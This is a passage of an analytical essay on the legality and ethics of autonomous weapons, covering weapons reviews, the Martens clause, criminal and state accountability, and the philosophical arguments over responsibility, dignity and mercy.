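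The ICRC notes that the Protocol addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Only people can do this in the legal sense. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine.

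Supporters of autonomous weapons can accept that the law addresses people. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also holds that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons rather than weapons, but it concludes that a weapon does not have to make legal judgements, provided that the person who uses it obeys the law. A homing torpedo, for example, is not expected to judge whether an attack is proportionate. In a 2014 article, Sassòli himself did not consider autonomous weapons inherently unlawful.

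The ICRC also accepts that the commander makes her assessment before activating the weapon, so its position is closer to the Pentagon's than it first appears. In 2025 the CCW's Chair asked delegations whether the law always requires human judgement while a weapon selects and engages targets, or sometimes allows people to exercise that judgement beforehand, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that people can exercise judgement before deployment. The Chair later moved human judgement from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons, Reaching Critical Will reported. This suggests that at least some states did not think existing law required such judgement.

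The duty to call off an attack is the best textual argument for keeping a person involved after launch. If nobody is watching, it can't become apparent that the target is civilian. An army could reply that the weapon acts too fast for a person to intervene. The ICRC answers that the army chose that weapon, and may have had to choose one that let a person intervene and spare civilians. This is persuasive for the drone in the town, because an operator-controlled drone could usually do the same job, but less so for a ship's defence against missiles, where waiting for a person could sink the ship. By the same rule, a commander might have to choose an autonomous weapon if it offered a similar military advantage and would harm fewer civilians.

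Existing law requires the commander to know enough before launch to judge what the weapon will attack, but it does not require a person to approve every target. She can make that judgment for the munition at sea, at least if she picks the area well, but not for the drone in the town.

### Weapons reviews and software that changes

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. No outside body checks these reviews, and states do not have to publish them. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), legal scholars have shown that these reviews can cover systems without a conventional physical form, because the test concerns a weapon's effects.

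Targeting software may perform less consistently from place to place than a rifle does. In a 2019 paper, the ICRC distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how well people can know how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Software that almost never failed in desert trials could still fail often in a town full of buses and delivery vans. A reviewer who knew only its overall failure rate could not tell whether an army could lawfully use it there.

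The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and argues that they are already unlawful because using one would be like firing blindly. Its requirement that the user be able to explain the weapon's output may be too strict. If extensive tests show what a weapon will attack in given conditions, a commander can direct it even if nobody can explain how its neural network reaches each result. An explanation would still help her judge when conditions differ too much from those in the tests.

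Tests of targeting software become less useful when the software learns or is updated. To be 95 per cent confident that the software mistakes fewer than one bus in 1,000 for a troop carrier, a reviewer would have to test it on about 3,000 buses without it once making that mistake. An update that helps it recognise tanks could make it worse at recognising buses, so the reviewer would have to repeat the test. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again whenever a change affects how it selects or engages targets.

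An army that updates its drones every week could automate much of each review by running the new version on recorded images, though this would cover only the situations in those recordings. It could also forbid changes between reviews. Neither method works for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because the software used in an attack may differ from the software the reviewer approved. The reviewer could approve such a weapon only if its designers had set strict limits on what it could learn.

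States have been reluctant to agree on common rules for reviews. According to the United Nations, Türkiye accepted the 2026 report's paragraph on them on the understanding that each state follows its own obligations. In a December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS told states not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. In September 2026, the Chair deleted the paragraph on manufacturing. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken obligations states already had.

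### The Martens clause

Some supporters of a ban argue that autonomous weapons are already illegal under the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Under the Protocol's version, people whom no treaty rule covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. Some think it makes a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience unlawful even if no treaty bans it. Human Rights Watch took roughly this view in *Heed the Call* (2018). Others think it only confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with fast-changing military technology, but it did not conclude that nuclear weapons were illegal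 in all circumstances. Britain had told the court that the clause does not make a weapon illegal by itself, and Russia had argued that later treaties made it redundant.

Public conscience is also hard to measure, and it is a weak basis for declaring a weapon illegal if opinion changes with the question. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries, published in 2021, found that 61 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. But Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more supportive when they considered that other countries might develop such weapons.

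The ICRC leaves the clause out of its 2026 legal analysis, which is based on the rules about attacks. Participants at an earlier ICRC meeting used the clause to discuss human agency, dignity and moral responsibility, according to L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*. The clause is probably more useful in this way, as a reason for states to write a new rule, than as proof that one already exists.

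### Who is legally responsible for an unlawful strike

According to the United Nations, one delegation at the 2026 talks argued that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime. *Warfare* (2026) describes the underlying concern that criminal law may fail to encourage responsible use because a machine has no criminal intent. It responds that the person who chose to use the weapon may be culpable.

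#### Intent and command responsibility

The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch any attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who sets a drone to kill everyone in a village is as guilty as one who orders soldiers to do it.

Recklessness is harder to prosecute. Suppose a commander knows that one in five people her drone attacks will be a civilian mistaken for a fighter. Any single strike carries only a risk of hitting a civilian, but over 20 independent strikes the chance of hitting at least one is about 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that she knew civilians would die, and her lawyer could answer that she was always trying to kill fighters. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International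 Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Negligence would not be enough in either court.

This gap in the law predates autonomous weapons. In October 2015, the crew of an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. Autonomous weapons would probably make such cases more common, since errors could kill people no soldier had looked at.

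Command responsibility doesn't fully close the accountability gap. A commander is liable if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But somebody under her command must have committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. She may still be liable for crimes by the officers who launched it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous system may act without communications or faster than a commander can intervene. She would then have to carry out most of her duty before a strike, by checking the tests, training her officers and grounding the weapon if an earlier strike looked suspicious. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if she let her officers keep using the weapon after several suspicious strikes.

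#### States and manufacturers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and this usually does not require proof that any individual had criminal intent. Using software does not change this. A claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule, because an attack can kill civilians even after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution.

Enforcement is the larger obstacle. One country's courts usually cannot hear claims about another country's military actions, and the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its authority. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, but the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability.

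Suing the manufacturer is seldom easier. Relatives of the dead also sued the American government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the lawsuits in 1992 because American law bars claims arising from combat. American contractors have another defence if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company whose software mistook a bus for a troop carrier could probably rely on one of these defences even if no person had been involved in the decision to fire.

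The table shows how the main question in each kind of case changes with the degree of human involvement.

| Basis for responsibility | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes | What did the operator know when she approved the attack? | Did the supervisor see the danger in time to stop it? | What did the commander know at launch? |
| Command responsibility | Did the commander tolerate unlawful approvals? | Did she tolerate supervisors who ignored unlawful attacks? | Did she tolerate unlawful launches? |
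| State responsibility | Did the operator have the information to check the target? | Could the supervisor really intervene? | Could the army have used a weapon that a person could stop? |
| Product liability | Did a defect mislead the operator? | Did a defect cause the attack or block the veto? | Did a defect cause the attack? |

#### A gap in law or in proof

The law on deliberate attacks on civilians is clear enough, but violations are hard to prove because the accused army holds the launch orders, target profile and test results a prosecutor would need. The law on reckless or negligent attacks has a gap, because even complete records might show only carelessness that is not a war crime. The main problem with claims against states is finding a court that can hear them.

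A human operator can tell investigators what happened in an attack, but may not do so honestly. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The operator may also take the blame for a software fault or for an order that gave her two seconds to decide. An autonomous weapon's log could be better evidence than her memory, if the army keeps it and gives it to investigators.

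States could narrow the legal gap by making it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon recklessly, without requiring a person in the loop. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the commander knew about the weapon's errors, so the law would work best if it also required armies to keep their test results and mission logs.

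## Whether it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill

Suppose an army had an autonomous drone that met every legal requirement and killed fewer civilians than its soldiers did. Some philosophers and lawyers would still think it wrong to let the drone choose whom to kill. They argue that nobody could fairly be blamed for its killings, that it would deny its victims recognition as people, or that it could never show mercy. Answering some of these objections would require much more human involvement than answering others.

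### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. It bombs them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom prosecutors should charge instead. His argument runs as follows:

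1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for its choices, because they could neither predict nor control them.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because her orders influenced the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
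5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks an army treats people like vermin if it kills them and nobody answers for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that every war includes some accidents for which nobody is to blame, so a weapon fails his test only if nobody is to blame for the deaths it typically causes.

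The fourth premise depends on what counts as punishment. An army could destroy the machine, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. Such a machine would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to die in place of soldiers would have no moral benefit.

Sparrow's argument applies only to "sufficiently autonomous" weapons, and he has in mind a machine that acts on something like beliefs and desires and revises them as it learns. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still morally similar to other long-range weapons. A drone whose software no longer changes after training is closer to those weapons than to his imaginary aircraft. If it attacks a surrendering soldier, it has probably misclassified him. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the Harpy, and probably doesn't apply to most of the weapons diplomats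 are discussing.

### Whether the commander is to blame

Sparrow compares his machine to a child soldier, whose commander does not fully control his choices but who is too young to be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, just as letting a learner drive alone is. On this view, a weapon's unpredictability is a reason to blame the commander who launched it.

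This is a good reply when a weapon is likely to go wrong. The case is harder when the makers tested a weapon carefully and it still kills the wrong person. Simpson and Müller compare it to a bridge. If the bridge collapses under a lorry that exceeds the posted weight limit, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money. The makers of a drone, the officials who approved it and the commander who used it could share responsibility in a similar way.

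There would still be some deaths for which nobody deserved blame. Simpson and Müller think this is acceptable if the weapon distributes risk fairly. Fairness is harder to show for a weapon than for a bridge, because the people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas civilians near a battle benefit from a drone only if it replaces something more dangerous to them.

Someone could also accept responsibility in advance for any deaths the weapon causes. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) calls this "blank check" responsibility, and *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) discusses a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. This would ensure that somebody answered for each death, but volunteering for blame doesn't make a person guilty, just as a man who offers to go to prison for whatever his neighbour does isn't guilty of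 his neighbour's crimes.

The better reason to hold the commander responsible is that she chose to run the risk. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm to be responsible for it. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, but he replies that armies advertise autonomous weapons as more accurate than shells, so their autonomy can't be just another kind of inaccuracy. But a weapon can be more accurate on average and still make mistakes that nobody foresaw. How much blame the commander deserves then depends on how large the risk was and how carefully she checked it.

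If a commander can broadly predict how a weapon will behave, her choice to launch it is enough to make her responsible. A supervisor with a working veto would also be responsible, but the argument doesn't require one. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes moving responsibility to an earlier stage, at which commanders would choose a certified program and set where, and for how long, it may operate.

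Only the kind of machine Sparrow imagines would need a person to approve each attack. Even that approval might not be enough, because the operator may rely on information from the machine. The argument applies to any attack that kills people, including one on a crewed ship, but not to a gun shooting down a missile over open sea.

### Dying as a match to a pattern

The dignity argument concerns how a person dies, even if he is a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sparrow, Jürgen Altmann and Noel Sharkey, develops it by comparison with a court. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he thinks a defendant has a right to have a person consider his case, including any argument that the rules do not fit it, even if computers one day reach the same verdicts as human judges.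 He thinks killing requires at least as much, namely an informed human decision "in each and every use of force".

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. A law that requires judges to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria settles a defendant's fate before anyone has considered him. An engineer who writes a target profile similarly settles the fate of anyone who matches it. That person becomes an object to destroy and has no chance to appeal to his attacker's humanity.

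Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), describe the victim as a data point in a process that has no conception of what it means to take a life, and Human Rights Watch uses similar words. Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put this argument about dignity ahead of warnings about civilian deaths, because those warnings imply that machines may kill soldiers freely once software can tell them from civilians. They also say that the dignity argument is good for campaigning because most people react viscerally to these weapons. The argument may still be right, but a strong reaction is not evidence for it.

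### Artillery, mines and bombing

Armies have long killed people without considering them individually. A gunner who shells a wood 20 kilometres away never sees the men in it, and a shell, like an autonomous weapon, cannot recognise anyone as a person. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a paper of the same name by Sparrow, concludes that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who writes on robot ethics, agrees that other weapons also compromise dignity, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

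Using a drone that checks whether someone is a soldier can even be more respectful than firing a shell, which makes no such check. It would be odd to consider an attack more respectful because the weapon could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that an officer who orders the shelling of a wood decides to kill whoever is in it at that moment. She can think about who they probably are and whether the attack is worth their deaths. When an autonomous drone searches a district for hours, nobody makes that decision about any particular place or moment. Heyns asks for human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though not necessarily before every shot, so ordinary shelling can meet his standard.

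Anti-personnel mines do not meet it, because a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier laid it. Sparrow thinks such mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Asaro counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons. The defenders are therefore consistent in objecting to both. However, the mine ban supports their argument only weakly, since governments joined it mainly because mines kill and injure civilians.

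This answer also limits what the dignity argument can prove. If an officer shows enough respect by choosing the place and moment when she shells a wood, the same choice should be enough when she sends a drone to search that wood for five minutes. If using the drone is wrong because nobody considers each man, then the shelling is wrong too.

How much human involvement dignity requires depends on whose version of the argument one accepts. Asaro's version requires a human in the loop, with enough time and information to decide, although he leaves open whether a treaty should exempt missile defences and some supervised systems. Heyns would allow a human on the loop if that person has real power to override the weapon. He would sometimes accept a human decision made at launch, as with a weapon that enters a building to kill one commander whom a person has identified, and spares the civilians around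 him.

Heyns's version is easier to defend because it doesn't imply that all artillery is wrong. It also explains why a long search over a wide area is worse than a short one over a small area. But it makes the difference between autonomous weapons and older ones a matter of degree, so it is a better argument for limits on time and area than for a complete ban.

Requiring a human to approve a strike doesn't guarantee that the reviewer recognizes the target as a person. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is accurate, a reviewer who spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male treated him as little more than a data point.

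Heyns discusses only force against people, but he thinks bystanders who die in an attack are even more clearly reduced to objects than the people targeted. The same reasoning would apply to sailors when an autonomous weapon sinks their warship, though the ICRC's proposed ban would not protect them. The reasoning wouldn't apply to attacks on unmanned objects with nobody nearby.

#### What killing does to those who kill

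Rosert and Sauer argue that it matters to the person dying whether a human or a machine chose to kill him, and that it matters even more to the society that kills him. A sceptic can object that he is dead either way, but they fear that if no soldier has to bear the burden of killing, the society will lose touch with its humanitarian norms. *Crimes of dispassion* similarly argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets.

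This reply seems to require some soldiers to suffer for what they have done so that their fellow citizens stay reluctant to fight. That comes close to using the soldiers as a means, which the dignity argument forbids. The concern is more persuasive if it means only that people should know about, and feel responsible for, the killing done in their name. Requiring commanders to answer publicly for each launch might achieve this without a person approving every target.

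### The argument from mercy

In December 1943 a German fighter pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a badly damaged American B-17 bomber. He could lawfully have shot it down, and would have earned a medal for it, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to show that human soldiers may hold fire either because the law forbids killing or because they think it wrong to kill this person now, even though the law allows it. Letting an autonomous weapon decide whether to fire removes the second reason.

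Mercy often depends on a detail that nobody would think to put in a rule. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote that he once chose not to shoot an enemy soldier because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. An army could save some lives by programming drones to spare men who are asleep or bathing. But its programmers would have to foresee each situation, and Heyns expects the weapons market to favour machines that use as much force as the law allows.

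How much autonomous weapons reduce the chance of mercy depends on what they replace. A gunner cannot take pity on men he never sees, so little mercy is lost when an autonomous drone replaces his gun. A pilot watching a man through a drone's camera can see him crouch or plead, so the man loses a real chance of being spared if software replaces her judgement.

#### Mercy and cruelty

Soldiers who are free to spare an enemy are also free to murder a prisoner. Ronald Arkin argues for robots partly by pointing to how often soldiers behave badly, and a machine would feel neither pity nor hatred. As a made-up example, suppose soldiers spare 20 enemy fighters out of pity and murder 20 civilians out of rage. A machine that did neither would cause the same number of deaths, but it would still be better, because the civilians had a right not to be killed and the fighters had no right to be spared. If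 the argument from mercy depends on the number of lives saved, mercy would have to be considerably more common than cruelty, and there are no reliable figures for how often soldiers show mercy.

But autonomous weapons do nothing to prevent cruelty by the people who command them. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and fleeing villagers and helped some of the villagers escape. If a government sent autonomous drones to kill villagers, none of the drones would intervene as Thompson did. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is too idealised, and warns that the weapons could make killing more routine and weaken moral restraint. They could therefore prevent crimes that soldiers commit against orders while making it easier for governments to order crimes. The danger is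 greatest with brutal governments, which are also the least likely to obey a ban.

A human in the loop has the most room for mercy, because the weapon does not attack unless she approves. A human on the loop can also show mercy, but only if she sees the target and has time to stop the attack. A commander at launch can choose restrictive rules, but she cannot take pity on someone nobody has seen yet. Mercy is not at issue when the target is an incoming missile, but limiting autonomous attacks to objects would not fully protect mercy, because some objects have people inside. The German pilot Franz Stigler, for example, spared an American bomber with its crew aboard.

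### If the machine would kill fewer innocent people

The hardest objection to all three arguments is that a commander should choose the weapon that kills fewer innocent people. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, accepts that leaving lethal decisions to machines may be an abdication of responsibility. But he argues that a commander who refuses artificial intelligence that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have "dirty hands", meaning she bears some guilt for the result.

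Heyns replies that human rights are not simply about saving the most lives. States forbid torture even when it might reveal where a bomb is hidden. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the military to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because it violated the dignity of the passengers.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because the passengers had a right not to be killed and prisoners have a right not to be tortured, whereas an enemy soldier in battle is already a lawful target. His complaint is therefore about how the army chose him. If the army respects that complaint by using a less accurate method, more civilians will die.

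Asaro's better answer is to keep the software but have it advise a soldier. An army could go further and require both the soldier and the software to approve an attack. Suppose that out of every 10,000 civilians who come into view, a soldier acting alone would wrongly fire at 500 and the software at 300. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly approve firing at only 15. In practice the figure would be higher, because the soldier would tend to trust the software. But she could still spare a lawful target out of pity, and the software could still block an attack she ordered in anger.

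This arrangement would slow the army down and make it miss some targets. But the attacks that happen too fast for a person to decide on are mostly against missiles and drones, where dignity and mercy rarely matter.

A conflict remains if the machine working alone would kill fewer civilians than any arrangement that includes a person. Dignity and mercy are good reasons to keep the person if the difference is small. But if it is large, civilians would be dying mainly so that a person could choose which enemy soldiers to kill, and that would be hard to justify to the civilians' families.
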